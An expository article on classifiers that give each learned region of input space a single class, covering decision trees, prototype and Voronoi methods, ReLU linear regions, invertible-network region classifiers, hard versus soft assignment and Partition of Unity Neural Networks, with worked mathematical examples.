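# Giving Each Learned Region of a Neural Classifier a Single Class

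## Learned regions, class labels and decision boundaries

A classifier is a rule that takes some measurements and returns one class from a fixed list, such as flower species or handwritten digits. Neural networks classify well, but their rule is a long chain of arithmetic that nobody can understand by reading it. One response is to build a network that divides its possible inputs into a modest number of regions, then give each region a single class. The model becomes a list of labeled regions. Whether that makes it easier to understand depends on what the regions look like, and the literature uses "region" for three different things.

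### A classifier on paper

When a classifier has two input features, a two-dimensional plot can show the class it assigns to every possible input. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) gives an example with the iris data, a standard set of measurements on 150 flowers, 50 each of the types Setosa, Versicolour and Virginica. Each flower is a point on a plot with petal width on one axis and petal length on the other. The plane of all possible points is the *input space*.

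Loh's classifier is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests. If the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm, the tree returns Setosa. For longer petals, it returns Versicolour if the petal width is below 1.75 cm and Virginica otherwise. The class the tree returns for an input is the input's *predicted class*. Colouring each point on a plot of petal length and width by its predicted class produces three blocks of colour. Each block is a *decision region*, the set of all inputs with the same predicted class. The lines between the blocks make up the *decision boundary*.

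A neural network reaches its predicted class by another route. Its last layer produces one number per class, the *class scores*, and the usual final step is the *softmax* function, which turns scores z₁, …, zₖ into

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The results are positive and sum to one, so one can read them as estimates of each class's probability given the input, as van den Berg (2016) explains in *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks*. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the decision boundary lies where the top two scores tie.

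Van den Berg also gives an alternative definition, under which a point belongs to a class only if its probability of being in that class reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.9 leaves an uncoloured strip along the boundary, where no class qualifies. The highest-probability definition leaves no such gaps, and the terminology below uses it.

### Three meanings of "region"

The iris tree has three leaves, the end points of its tests, and each leaf corresponds to one block of the paper. These blocks are *learned regions*, parts of the input space that the model marks off during training. We can use the error counts that Loh prints to reconstruct how many training flowers of each class fall in each block. The Setosa leaf holds all 50 Setosa flowers and no others, the Versicolour leaf holds 49 Versicolour and 5 Virginica, and the Virginica leaf holds 45 Virginica and 1 Versicolour. Converting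 these counts to proportions gives a *class table*, which lists the class probabilities for each region.

| Learned region | Setosa | Versicolour | Virginica | Region label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length below 2.45 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | Setosa |
| longer, width below 1.75 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | Versicolour |
| longer, width 1.75 or more | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Virginica |

The *region label* is the most probable class in the row. A model that keeps only the label discards the other classes' probabilities, such as the 9% probability of Virginica in the Versicolour leaf.

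Other models mark off their regions with *centres*. A centre is a learned point, and its region contains every input that is closer to it than to any other centre. Mathematicians call this a Voronoi cell. The borders between cells are straight. A point x is equally far from centres m₁ and m₂ when |x − m₁|² = |x − m₂|². Expand both sides and the |x|² terms cancel, which leaves

2(m₂ − m₁)·x = |m₂|² − |m₁|².

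That is the equation of a line, or of a flat surface when there are more than two features. Princeton University's *Decision Boundaries* describes the border geometrically as the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the two centres. A prediction can blend the class tables of all the regions (*soft assignment*) or use only the table of the best-matching region (*hard assignment*).

*Linear regions*, by contrast, arise in networks made of ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that activate the same units. Within each region, the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant).

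With two input features, each ReLU in the first layer divides the input plane along a line and is active on one side and inactive on the other. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, so three units give at most seven linear regions, even though there are 2³ = 8 combinations of active and inactive units. In the example that Huchette and colleagues draw, no input leaves all three units inactive. If the input has at least as many features as the layer has units, all 2ⁿ combinations of n units can occur. With 1,000 features, a single layer of twenty ReLUs can produce over a million linear regions.

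The designer of a centre-based model can decide how many centres to use, but nobody directly chooses the number of linear regions in a network. A linear region also has a formula but no assigned class, and different classes may score highest in different parts of it.

### The same four points, divided in different ways

The XOR problem consists of four points at the corners of a square. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to the negative class, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to the positive class. It is a standard test case because no single straight line separates the two classes.

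With a centre on each corner, the bisectors are the two axes, so the learned regions are the four quadrants, and each takes the class of its corner. The quadrants form two decision regions, each consisting of two opposite quadrants. Changing the label of the upper-right quadrant to positive leaves the learned regions unchanged, but three of them now share a class and merge into one L-shaped decision region. The two half-axes inside the L still separate learned regions but are no longer part of the decision boundary.

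Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, solve the same problem with two ReLUs, both of which depend only on the sum s = x + y. The formula as printed does not reproduce their own table of outputs, but with output weights of 2 and −3 it does:

f = 2·max(s + 1, 0) − 3·max(s, 0) − 1,

where the predicted class is positive if f is above zero. One unit switches on at s = −1 and the other at s = 0, so the plane falls into three diagonal bands. (A fourth combination would need s to be above 0 and below −1 at once, so it never occurs.) Moving from the lower left of the plane to the upper right gives this sequence:

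| Range of s | Formula in force | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | −1 | negative |
| −1 to −½ | 2s + 1 | negative |
| −½ to 0 | 2s + 1 | positive |
| 0 to 1 | 1 − s | positive |
| above 1 | 1 − s | negative |

In the XOR network, the borders between linear regions never coincide with the borders between classes. The formula changes at s = −1 and s = 0, while the class changes at s = −½ and s = 1, each in the interior of a linear region. The positive decision region is a single strip made from parts of two linear regions, and the negative one lies in two separate pieces on either side of it. Huchette and colleagues describe the general pattern. Dividing each linear region according to which class has the highest score gives parts that are also flat-sided shapes, and the decision region of a class is the union of its parts. The five rows of the table are those parts for the XOR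 network.

The centre-based classifier and the ReLU network agree on all four corners but disagree over much of the plane, so perfect accuracy on the data does not determine where the boundary lies between and beyond the data points. At (3, −1), for example, the nearest centre is positive, but the ReLU network classifies the point as negative because s = 2.

### Convex, connected, simply connected

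A shape is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a horseshoe is not, because the line between its tips crosses the gap. A shape is *connected* if any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it, which may curve, so a horseshoe is connected. Two separate islands, taken as one shape, are not connected, even if each island is convex.

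A shape is *simply connected* if it is connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the shape. The horseshoe is simply connected, but a ring is not, because a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point. *Input Invex Neural Network* (Sapkota and Bhattarai, 2021) describes simply connected sets as sets without holes, which is accurate for connected shapes in the plane but can mislead in higher dimensions. The surface of a sphere, for example, encloses a hollow but is simply connected, since any loop on it can shrink to a point. Some texts use the term more loosely. Princeton University contrasts "simply connected" decision regions with regions made of two or more non-touching pieces, but this is the distinction between connected and disconnected, since a ring is in one piece without being simply connected.

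A Voronoi cell is always convex. In two dimensions, the points closer to its centre than to another centre fill a half-plane, and the cell is the intersection of all such half-planes. Linear regions are also convex, as are the leaves of a decision tree whose tests each involve one feature. In two dimensions, these leaves are rectangles, possibly unbounded on some sides. Decision regions need not be convex. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) describes a ReLU network with two inputs in which one class occupies two pieces, one entirely below x₂ = 1 and the other entirely above x₂ = 4.

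A class made up of disconnected parts can still be labelled by region. Sapkota and Bhattarai observe that any disconnected set can be written as a union of connected sets, so a model can cover each part with its own region and give those regions the same label.

### Where labelled regions come from

Labelled regions are decades older than deep networks. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied the rule that gives a new point the class of the nearest point already classified. Each stored example is then the centre of its own labelled cell, so there are as many regions as examples. To reduce that number, Chang (1974) developed an algorithm that generated prototypes, points that stand in for training samples, and compared the result with a classifier that used all 514 samples of a training set.

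In the late 1980s Teuvo Kohonen introduced learning vector quantization (LVQ), which moves labelled prototypes during training. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, describe the variant LVQ2.1. When a training sample falls near the midplane between its two closest prototypes and only one of them has the right class, LVQ2.1 moves that prototype a small step towards the sample and the other a small step away. This shifts the border between their regions without changing either label. A region in LVQ therefore has a single class from the start, whereas a model with class tables first learns probabilities and can take the label from them afterwards. Under hard assignment, both approaches give each region a constant class, as *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) states for the Voronoi cells of prototype classifiers.

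Statisticians came to labelled regions through decision trees. Loh's history starts with AID, a 1963 algorithm for predicting numbers. THAID extended the idea to classes in 1972, and CART revived interest in 1984 by growing a large tree and pruning it back. Classification tree algorithms search for splits that leave each node as close as possible to a single class. They often measure how mixed a node is with the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squared class proportions. After the first test on the iris data, the remaining node holds 50 Versicolour and 50 Virginica flowers, so its Gini index is 0.5. The split on petal width divides that node into leaves with indices of about 0.17 and 0.04.

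The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* explains that when all the training cases in a node share a class, the node becomes a leaf with that class. A mixed leaf is usually labeled with its majority class. Several leaves can share a label. For example, *Classification and regression trees* (2011) includes a tree with four leaves and three classes.

People have long claimed that such models are easy to understand. Nova and Estévez call LVQ classifiers particularly intuitive because they are built from typical representatives of each class and the cells around them. They contrast these classifiers with ordinary neural networks, which have a reputation as black boxes. Sapkota and Bhattarai, who carry the idea over to neural networks, consider the result interpretable because we know there are exactly N local regions, each with its class. That seems a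 low bar, since there might be ten regions or ten thousand, and nobody can look at a region in a thousand-dimensional space the way one looks at a block of colour on paper. It is therefore an open question whether one class per region makes a classifier easier to understand in practice, and how much accuracy and information are lost.

The coloured iris plane shows the tree's whole decision boundary because the tree uses only two features. Image classifiers frequently have inputs with at least 1,000 dimensions, as Sattelberg and colleagues point out. A two-dimensional drawing of their decision boundary is either a flat cut through the input space or a projection of it, so it may not represent the full boundary reliably.

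## How a network can divide its input space into labelled regions

The cells around a set of centres have flat sides, so a classifier that places its centres directly among the data may need many of them to follow the curved border of a class. The design that Sapkota and Bhattarai posted in June 2021 and last revised in August 2024 first uses a neural network to move every input to a new position, then finds the nearest centre there. The flat borders between cells correspond to curved borders among the original inputs.

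The network that bends the input space must be *invertible*, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs and each input can be recovered from its output.

### From an input to class probabilities

Suppose the model has R regions with centres c₁, …, c_R. Given an input x, it first computes z = f(x), where f is the invertible network. It then measures the distance from z to each centre, adds a learned offset bᵢ, and turns the results into weights with a softmax:

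wᵢ = exp(−s(|z − cᵢ| + bᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−s(|z − cⱼ| + bⱼ)).

If the offsets are equal, the nearest centre gets the largest weight, and a larger scale s increases its lead. Each region also has a row in the class table, where Pᵢₖ is the probability of class k in region i. The predicted probability of class k is a weighted average over the regions:

pₖ = w₁P₁ₖ + … + w_R P_Rₖ.

For example, two centres at distances 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 when s = 1 and the offsets are zero. If the class table gives a class a probability of 0.9 in the nearer region and 0.2 in the farther one, the model's output for that class is about 0.71.

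Apart from a normalisation of the distances, the pseudocode that Sapkota and Bhattarai give comes down to this:

```
z      = invertible_network(x)
score  = -(distance(z, centres) + offsets) * exp(t)
if hard: weight = softmax(score * 1e9)
else:    weight = softmax(score)
output = weight @ class_table
```

The scale s is exp(t), so it stays positive whatever value t takes in training. Multiplying the scores by a billion gives practically all the weight to the best-matching region, which is hard assignment.

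### Bending the space without folding it

The function f(x, y) = (x, y − x²) is a simple invertible map of the plane. It slides each vertical line down by x², and adding x² back undoes it. Coupling layers, a common building block of invertible networks, work the same way. They leave some coordinates unchanged and shift the rest by an amount computed from the unchanged ones.

Sapkota and Bhattarai use a different building block, the invertible residual layer. It returns x + g(x), where g is a small network that shrinks distances, meaning that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for some L below 1. If two inputs x and x′ had the same output, x − x′ would equal g(x′) − g(x), whose length is at most L|x − x′|. Because L is below 1, this is possible only if |x − x′| is zero, so x and x′ must be the same point.

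We can recover the layer's input x from an output y by starting with y as a guess for x and repeatedly replacing the guess with y − g(guess). Each step multiplies the error by at most L, so the guesses converge. This works for any y, so every point of the new space is an output of the layer.

The condition on g has to be enforced, which spectral normalisation does by limiting how far each weight matrix can stretch its input. Sapkota and Bhattarai note that without spectral normalisation a residual network need not be invertible. The network must also keep the number of coordinates the same. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, takes in 3,072 numbers and returns 3,072. When it halves the height and width of the image, it stores four times as many values at each position, whereas an ordinary image network would discard detail.

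### Why each region stays in one piece

Take the map f(x, y) = (x, y − x²) and put two centres in the new space, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The border between their cells is the horizontal axis. In the original plane, this border is the parabola y = x².

The region below the parabola is not convex, because it contains (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) but not the point halfway between them, (0, 0.5). We can find a path between the two points that stays in the region by mapping them to the new space, where they become (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). The straight line between these stays inside the cell because the cell is convex. Mapping the line back gives the curve y = x² − 0.5, which stays below the parabola and connects the two original points.

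The same argument works in any number of dimensions, provided the map and its inverse are both continuous. The straight line between the two inputs in the new space stays inside the convex cell, so mapping it back gives a path that joins them within the region. The region is also simply connected, because any loop in the cell can be shrunk to a point without leaving it, and every stage of the shrinking can be mapped back.

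Unequal offsets bend the borders into hyperbolas, so some cells are no longer convex, but every cell is still simply connected. Moving straight from any point of a cell towards its centre reduces the distance to that centre by one unit per unit moved, and the distance to any other centre by at most that much. The point therefore stays in the cell all the way to the centre. This makes the cell *star-shaped*, meaning that a straight line inside it joins every point to the centre, and star-shaped sets are simply connected. The argument assumes that the offsets do not vary with the input.

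One limit of the guarantee is that it covers the whole input space, including points that could never occur as data. If y cannot be negative in the parabola example, the path above is unavailable because it passes through (0, −0.5), and the rest of the lower region splits into two pieces, one on either side of x = 0. Similarly, pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so two images in the same region might be connected only through arrays of numbers that are not images.

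The guarantee also applies to learned regions, not to classes, so a class with several regions may still be disconnected. Using exactly one region per class would force every class into a single piece. Sapkota and Bhattarai think this may suit some datasets poorly, so they allow several regions per class.

### Invex functions

Sapkota and Bhattarai arrived at their design through *invex functions*, a generalisation of convex functions. A differentiable function f is invex if there is some vector-valued function η such that, for all points a and b,

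f(a) − f(b) ≥ η(a, b)·∇f(b),

where ∇f(b) is the gradient, the vector of slopes at b. Choosing η(a, b) = a − b gives the ordinary definition of a convex function.

At a point b where the gradient is zero, the right-hand side of the definition is zero whatever η is, so f(b) ≤ f(a) for every a. Where the gradient is not zero, a suitable η always exists. Invex functions are therefore exactly the functions whose points of zero gradient are all global minima. They can have winding valleys, but no local minimum higher than the global minimum.

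The distance to a centre is convex, and its graph is a cone. The distance after the invertible network, |f(x) − c|, is usually not convex in x, but it is still invex away from the tip of the cone, where it has no gradient. By the chain rule, the network cannot create a new flat point as long as its matrix of derivatives is invertible everywhere. The paper simplifies this condition to "differentiable, invertible", which is slightly too weak, because x³ is differentiable and invertible but has a flat point at zero that is not a minimum. Smooth residual layers with a distance-shrinking g meet the full condition.

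A bigger problem is the claim that the set of points where an invex function lies below a threshold is always simply connected. The function (1 − x²)eʸ is a counterexample. It has no flat points, so it is invex, but it is below −1 in two separate areas, one on the left of the plane and one on the right. Invexity alone therefore doesn't guarantee connected regions, but the classifier's regions are still connected because of the shape of the cells and the invertible map.

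### How more flexible scores break the guarantee

Replacing distances with functions that can take more varied shapes might improve the classifier. Amos, Xu and Kolter's *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2017) describes networks whose parameters are constrained so that the output is a convex function of the input. Sapkota and Bhattarai consider putting one of these on top of an invertible network, which gives a flexible invex function, but they choose the plain cone because it is easier to implement and has a centre that can be displayed.

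When a model has many regions, there is a stronger reason to use distances. The paper shows that assigning each point to the largest of several convex or invex functions can produce disconnected regions. In one dimension, for example, suppose the scores are 2|x| and |x| + 1, and the lower score wins. Both are convex and lowest at zero. The first wins between −1 and 1, which leaves the second with two separate pieces, one on each side. Distances avoid this problem because they all rise at the same rate as one moves directly away from their centres.

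Gaussians of unequal variance fail in the same way. If two bell curves are both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the narrow one is higher up to about 1.36 from zero on both sides, and the wide one is higher beyond that. With equal variances, the squared terms cancel and the borders are flat. Izmailov and colleagues had earlier placed Gaussians on an invertible network. Sapkota and Bhattarai argue that this model is readable because its Gaussians all have the same round shape, and that learned shapes could split its clusters into separate pieces.

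The leaves of a decision tree could replace nearest-centre cells, but only if every split is a flat cut, because curved splits can leave a leaf in two disconnected pieces.

### What an ordinary network guarantees

Ordinary classifiers also have convex regions, but in a different space. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, give a short proof. Call the inputs to the last layer the *features*, z, and let the score of class k be a linear function aₖ(z). Take two feature vectors z_A and z_B that both belong to class k, and any point between them, λz_A + (1 − λ)z_B. Because the scores are linear, each class's score at this point is the same weighted average of its scores at the two ends:

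aₖ(λz_A + (1 − λ)z_B) = λaₖ(z_A) + (1 − λ)aₖ(z_B).

If a linear output layer scores class k above every other class at two points in feature space, it also does so at every point on the line segment between them. The region assigned to class k is therefore convex in feature space, with or without the softmax.

A class can be convex in feature space but disconnected in the input space, as in the two-unit XOR network. Its features are h₁ = max(s + 1, 0) and h₂ = max(s, 0), where s = x + y. The negative class fills the convex region on one side of the line 2h₁ − 3h₂ = 1 in feature space, but it forms two separate pieces in the input space.

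A straight line connecting the pieces in feature space does not map back to a path in the input plane. The corner (−1, −1) has features (0, 0), and the corner (1, 1) has features (3, 2). The point halfway between them is (1.5, 1), but no input has these features, because h₂ = 1 requires s = 1, which gives h₁ = 2. The network also folds the plane, sending both positive corners to the same feature vector, (1, 0).

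Tětková and colleagues also measured how convex class regions are at earlier layers. They took pairs of examples that a model assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between each pair's representations, and ran the rest of the network on each point. The score is the share of points that the network assigned to the same class as the pair. For a pretrained model of human movement, the score was about 80% at the first layer they examined and 100% at the last, as the proof requires.

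*Topology Applied to Machine Learning*, a survey, describes experiments by Naitzat and colleagues in which a dataset's topology (roughly, its pieces and holes) became simpler from layer to layer of a neural network. A continuous map with a continuous inverse preserves the number of pieces and holes, so it cannot simplify the data in this way. An ordinary network can therefore gather a scattered class into one place, while the invertible design needs at least one region for each isolated part.

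Sapkota and Bhattarai accept this drawback to keep a direct link between regions and inputs. Nearest-centre cells on an ordinary network would be just as simple in feature space, but one cell could correspond to several distant parts of the input space. An ordinary multi-layer classifier on top of an invertible network would have the same problem, because the folding would happen in the classifier's layers instead.

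### The gradient-penalty method

Before the invertible design, Sapkota and Bhattarai had developed a method that works with ordinary networks. The network computes a single number g(x), and training pushes this number to increase in every direction away from a learned centre x*:

∇g(x)·(x − x*) / |x − x*| > 0 for every x other than x*.

If the condition holds everywhere, g rises along each ray from x*. The points where g is below a threshold then form a star-shaped region, which is always connected.

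Star-shaped regions are fairly restrictive. A network with such regions could not completely separate two interlocking spirals, probably because rays from the centre cross one arm on the way to the other. Sapkota and Bhattarai therefore added a second round of training, which freezes the function f, adds a new network g, and requires f + g to increase in the direction of ∇f, so that ∇(f + g)·∇f > 0. One such round was enough to separate the spirals. They support this extension with an argument in one dimension and pictures in two, and say they have no proof for higher dimensions.

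Training enforces the condition with a penalty at points where g rises too slowly or falls. At those points, it also shrinks the learning signal from the classification task to near zero so the signal cannot counteract the penalty. Both measures apply only at the points that training samples.

One network for recognising the handwritten digit 8 met the condition at every training and test image, but when Sapkota and Bhattarai added a million random points to the check, it met the condition at only 6.5% of the total. The equivalent networks for 0, 2, 5 and 9 met it at every point checked. Sapkota and Bhattarai point out that a function that fails the condition may still be invex, but is no longer guaranteed to be.

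The method also needs one network per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Comparing scores can split regions apart, and Sapkota and Bhattarai acknowledge that the combined classifier does not consist only of connected sets.

### Why distances are easier to read than linear scores

In most networks, units compute linear scores of the form w·z + b. Sapkota (2024), in *Metric as Transform*, argues that distances are easier to interpret. The |z|² terms cancel when one compares squared distances, so the nearest centre c is the one with the highest value of c·z − |c|²/2, which is a linear score. A linear layer can therefore produce any nearest-centre partition, and the advantage of distances is that the learned parameters are easier to interpret.

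A linear unit's weight vector can lie outside the region where that unit has the highest score. For example, two linear units in one dimension with weights 1 and 3 and no offsets have scores z and 3z. The first has the higher score when z is negative, but its weight, read as a position, is 1, which is in the second unit's region. If units are instead compared by distance to their centres, without offsets, each centre lies in its own cell because its distance from itself is zero. A large enough offset can leave a cell empty. Distance is also smallest at the centre, so the centre is the best-matching input, whereas a linear score grows without limit and has no best-matching input.

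One can also run the invertible network backwards from a centre to get a full-size input, such as an image, though it may not resemble any real example. Sapkota and Bhattarai suggest also looking at a region's medoid, the data point with the smallest total distance to the others, but they warn that using it as the centre would move the borders.

Using distances lowered accuracy only modestly, if at all, in Sapkota's tests. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, he replaced the first layer of a two-layer network with distances, and average accuracy fell by two to three percentage points, depending on the number of units. In a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, the best of four runs reached 93.06% with distances and 92.8% with linear units.

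Distances alone do not make a region's influence local, however, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. With centres at 0 and 1 on a line and s = 1, the second centre has a weight of 0.73 at z = 1. At z = 1,000, the distances are 1,000 and 999, and the weight is still 0.73. Sapkota adds an extra entry to the softmax with a constant distance ε, which gets the largest weight when every real centre is further away than ε. With ε = 5, the extra entry gets about 0.5% of the weight at z = 1 and practically all of it at z = 1,000, so the model can indicate that an input resembles none of its centres.

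## What changes when each region gets a single class

The region-based classifier in the previous section uses the soft rule, pₖ = w₁P₁ₖ + … + w_R P_Rₖ, where wᵢ is the weight of region i and Pᵢₖ is its probability for class k. The hard rule uses only the probabilities of the region m with the largest weight:

pₖ = Pₘₖ.

The predicted class is then the top entry in row m of the class table.

Turning a soft classifier into a list of labelled regions takes two separate changes. Hard assignment sets the largest weight to 1 and the other weights to 0. Labelling does the same to each row of the class table, setting its largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. A designer can make either change without the other, which gives four classifiers:

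| | Class tables kept | Region labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Soft weights | Average of all the tables | Total weight of the regions with each label |
| Hard assignment | Table of the best-matching region | Label of the best-matching region |

In the bottom row of this table, labelling doesn't change any predictions. A region with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same top class as one with 1, 0 and 0, so labelling removes only the information that the top class had a probability of 0.6.

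In the top row, labelling can change the prediction. Suppose an input gives weight 0.6 to one region and 0.4 to another. The first region's table gives class A a probability of 0.55, the second's gives it 0.1, and class B gets the rest in each. The soft rule gives A a total of 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37, so it predicts B. If the regions keep only their labels, A and B, then A gets 0.6 and the prediction changes to A.

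Combining soft weights with labels is an established approach. *Robust soft LVQ*, a relative of the prototype methods from the 1980s, gives each prototype one class and adds up the contributions of prototypes with the same class, as *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) describes.

### A boundary inside a region

Labelling every region does not by itself put the decision boundary on the borders between regions. For example, suppose class A has a centre at 0 on a line and class B has centres at −1 and 1. Each weight is proportional to exp(−s × distance), where s is the scale from the previous section, and the offsets are zero.

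Under hard assignment, the prediction is A wherever the centre at 0 is the nearest, so the boundary is at ±0.5 for any s.

Under soft assignment, A competes with the two B regions combined. For x between 0 and 1, the distances to the centres at 0, 1 and −1 are x, 1 − x and 1 + x, so A wins when

exp(−sx) > exp(−s(1 − x)) + exp(−s(1 + x)).

Multiplying both sides by exp(s(1 + x)) gives

exp(s) > exp(2sx) + 1,

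and solving for x gives

x < ln(exp(s) − 1) / (2s).

By symmetry, the same limit applies on the left. Points beyond 1 cannot be classified as A, because they are closer to the centre at 1 than to the centre at 0, and the region around 1 alone outweighs A's.

| Scale s | Soft boundary | Share of A's learned region predicted as A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0% |
| 1 | ±0.271 | 54% |
| 2 | ±0.464 | 93% |
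| 5 | ±0.499 | 99.9% |

At x = 0.4 with s = 1, for example, the A region has a weight of 0.46 and the two B regions have weights of 0.37 and 0.17. The A region is the best match, but the classifier predicts B because the two B regions total 0.54.

When s is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the soft rule never predicts A, even at A's own centre. The weights there are in the ratio 1 to exp(−s) to exp(−s), so the rule predicts A only if 2·exp(−s) is less than 1. With n centres of class B, all at distance 1 from A's centre, the threshold rises to ln n, or about 4.6 when n is 99.

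A list of labelled regions would therefore describe the soft classifier at s = 0.5 incorrectly, because it would include a region labelled A even though the classifier never returns A.

### When the two rules agree

If every region has a single class, the soft and hard rules agree wherever one region's weight exceeds one half. That region is the best match, so the hard rule picks its class. The soft rule picks the same class because that class has more than half of the total weight.

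The condition is sufficient for the rules to agree, but not necessary. At x = 0.6 with s = 1, the largest weight is only 0.47, but both rules predict B. The rules can disagree only if at least two regions share a class, since otherwise the region with the largest weight belongs to the class with the largest total.

Mixed class tables need a higher threshold. Let d be the gap between the two highest probabilities in the best-matching region's table, and w its weight. Its top class leads any other class by at least wd within that region, and the remaining regions can reduce this lead by at most 1 − w. The soft rule therefore agrees with the hard rule whenever

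w > 1 / (1 + d).

For a single-class table, d is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The Versicolour row of the iris table, with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, has a threshold of about 0.55. A row with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has a threshold of about 0.91. A badly mixed region therefore determines the soft prediction only where it has almost all the weight.

The choice of rule also affects how the connectedness guarantee from the previous section applies to decision regions. The guarantee covers the cells around the centres, and under hard assignment each decision region is a union of those cells. The soft boundary can cut through the cells, and the guarantee does not cover the resulting pieces. Sapkota and Bhattarai draw both versions for a two-dimensional toy problem and describe the soft boundary as difficult to interpret and the hard one as easier.

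### The case for keeping the probabilities

In *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions*, Aldroubi (2026) argues that all-or-nothing regions are too rigid for learning from limited and noisy data. The true class borders are unknown, and an input near a border may not have a class probability of exactly 0 or 1. In the iris tree, increasing the petal width of a long-petalled flower from 1.74 to 1.76 cm raises its probability of being Virginica from 0.09 to 0.98. If each region has only a class label, the probability rises from 0 to 1. Both increases are implausibly large for a 0.02 cm difference in petal width.

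Jumps also make training harder. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Under hard assignment, moving a centre slightly usually leaves every training input in its current region, so the error stays the same. The gradient is then zero and doesn't show which way to move the centre. The class tables still receive a useful gradient, but the centres and the invertible network do not.

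Hard regions can be trained in other ways. LVQ moves its prototypes with a hand-written rule, and decision trees search through possible splits. Training the regions together with a deep network is difficult, which is also why soft decision trees replace yes-or-no branches with weighted ones.

Another objection is that a single label hides how mixed its region is. A region with class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same label as one with 0.99 and 0.01. Research on *soft-label prototypes*, points that carry a value for each class instead of a single class, shows how much information can be lost this way. *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning* (2020) investigates how to separate N classes with fewer than N such prototypes.

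A small example shows how this is possible. Put prototypes at 0 and 1 on a line, with these tables:

| Prototype | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| at 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

*Learning New Tasks from a Few Examples with Soft-Label Prototypes* (2022) weights the two nearest prototypes by one over their distance and predicts the class with the largest total. For a point x between prototypes at 0 and 1, the weights are 1 − x and x after scaling to sum to one. The scores are 0.6(1 − x) for A, 0.6x for B and 0.4 for C, so the prediction is C for every x between one third and two thirds. If each prototype keeps only its top class, they are labelled A and B, and the classifier can no longer predict C.

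According to *One Line To Rule Them All* (2021), the main theorem of the earlier work is that two well-designed soft-label prototypes can separate any finite number of classes. In the example, each class's score is a straight line in x, and which of the N lines is highest can change N − 1 times between the prototypes. If each prototype keeps only a single class label, two prototypes can separate at most two classes. These tables are carefully constructed, however, and *One Line To Rule Them All* notes that the theory had not yet led to a practical algorithm. They are an extreme case of how much can be lost by keeping only the labels, and a trained classifier may lose far less.

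### Partition of Unity Neural Networks

Aldroubi's alternative keeps the regions but makes the boundaries between them gradual. A *partition of unity* is a set of functions that are never negative and add up to one at every point. Hard regions give one such set, in which each function is 1 inside its region and 0 outside. A Partition of Unity Neural Network (PUNN) learns smooth functions h₁, …, hₖ instead and uses them directly as class probabilities.

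The network computes these functions from *gates*, q₁, …, qₖ₋₁, each of which returns a number between 0 and 1 for the input:

h₁ = q₁

hᵢ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qᵢ₋₁)qᵢ, for i from 2 to k − 1

hₖ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₖ₋₁).

The first gate takes a share q₁ of the total probability. The second takes a share q₂ of what is left, and so on, with the remainder going to the last class. The class probabilities therefore sum to one without a softmax. All the gates see the same input and train together, so their order affects only how the probabilities are calculated.

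Aldroubi gives the example of an ambiguous handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. The gates for 2, 3 and 7 return 0.31, 0.37 and 1.00, and the other gates that affect the result return roughly zero. The digit 2 therefore gets 0.31, the digit 3 gets 0.69 × 0.37 ≈ 0.26, and the digit 7 gets the remaining 0.43. The prediction is correct, and the gate values show which classes competed with it. In another example, the network mistakes a 5 for a 6 because the gate for 5 returns only 0.023.

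These gate values depend on the order of the classes. If the order were 7, 3, 2, the same three probabilities would require gates of about 0.43, 0.46 and 1.00. The gate for 2 would rise from 0.31 to 1.00 although the probability of a 2 had not changed. Only the first gate's value therefore measures how much the image resembles that gate's digit.

A class that occupies several separate areas can have several functions, or *parts*. The model adds up the parts of each class and predicts the class with the largest sum. This is the soft rule with a single label per region, so the largest part need not belong to the predicted class, as in the example on the line. By the same test as before, the label of the largest part is certain to match the prediction if that part exceeds one half.

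In Aldroubi's experiments, the gates had little or no cost in accuracy:

| Data | PUNN accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Four two-dimensional toy problems | 98.5–100% | Ordinary network: 98.5–100% |
| MNIST, ten different class orders | 97.26–97.60% | No ordinary network in this test |
| CIFAR-100, with 20 parts per class | 70.65% | Softmax network of similar size: 71.76% |

The toy results come from one training run each, with 200 test points per problem, so a single error amounts to half a percentage point. On MNIST, changing the class order had about as much effect as changing the random starting point. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, so the network had 2,000 parts. Both CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three runs.

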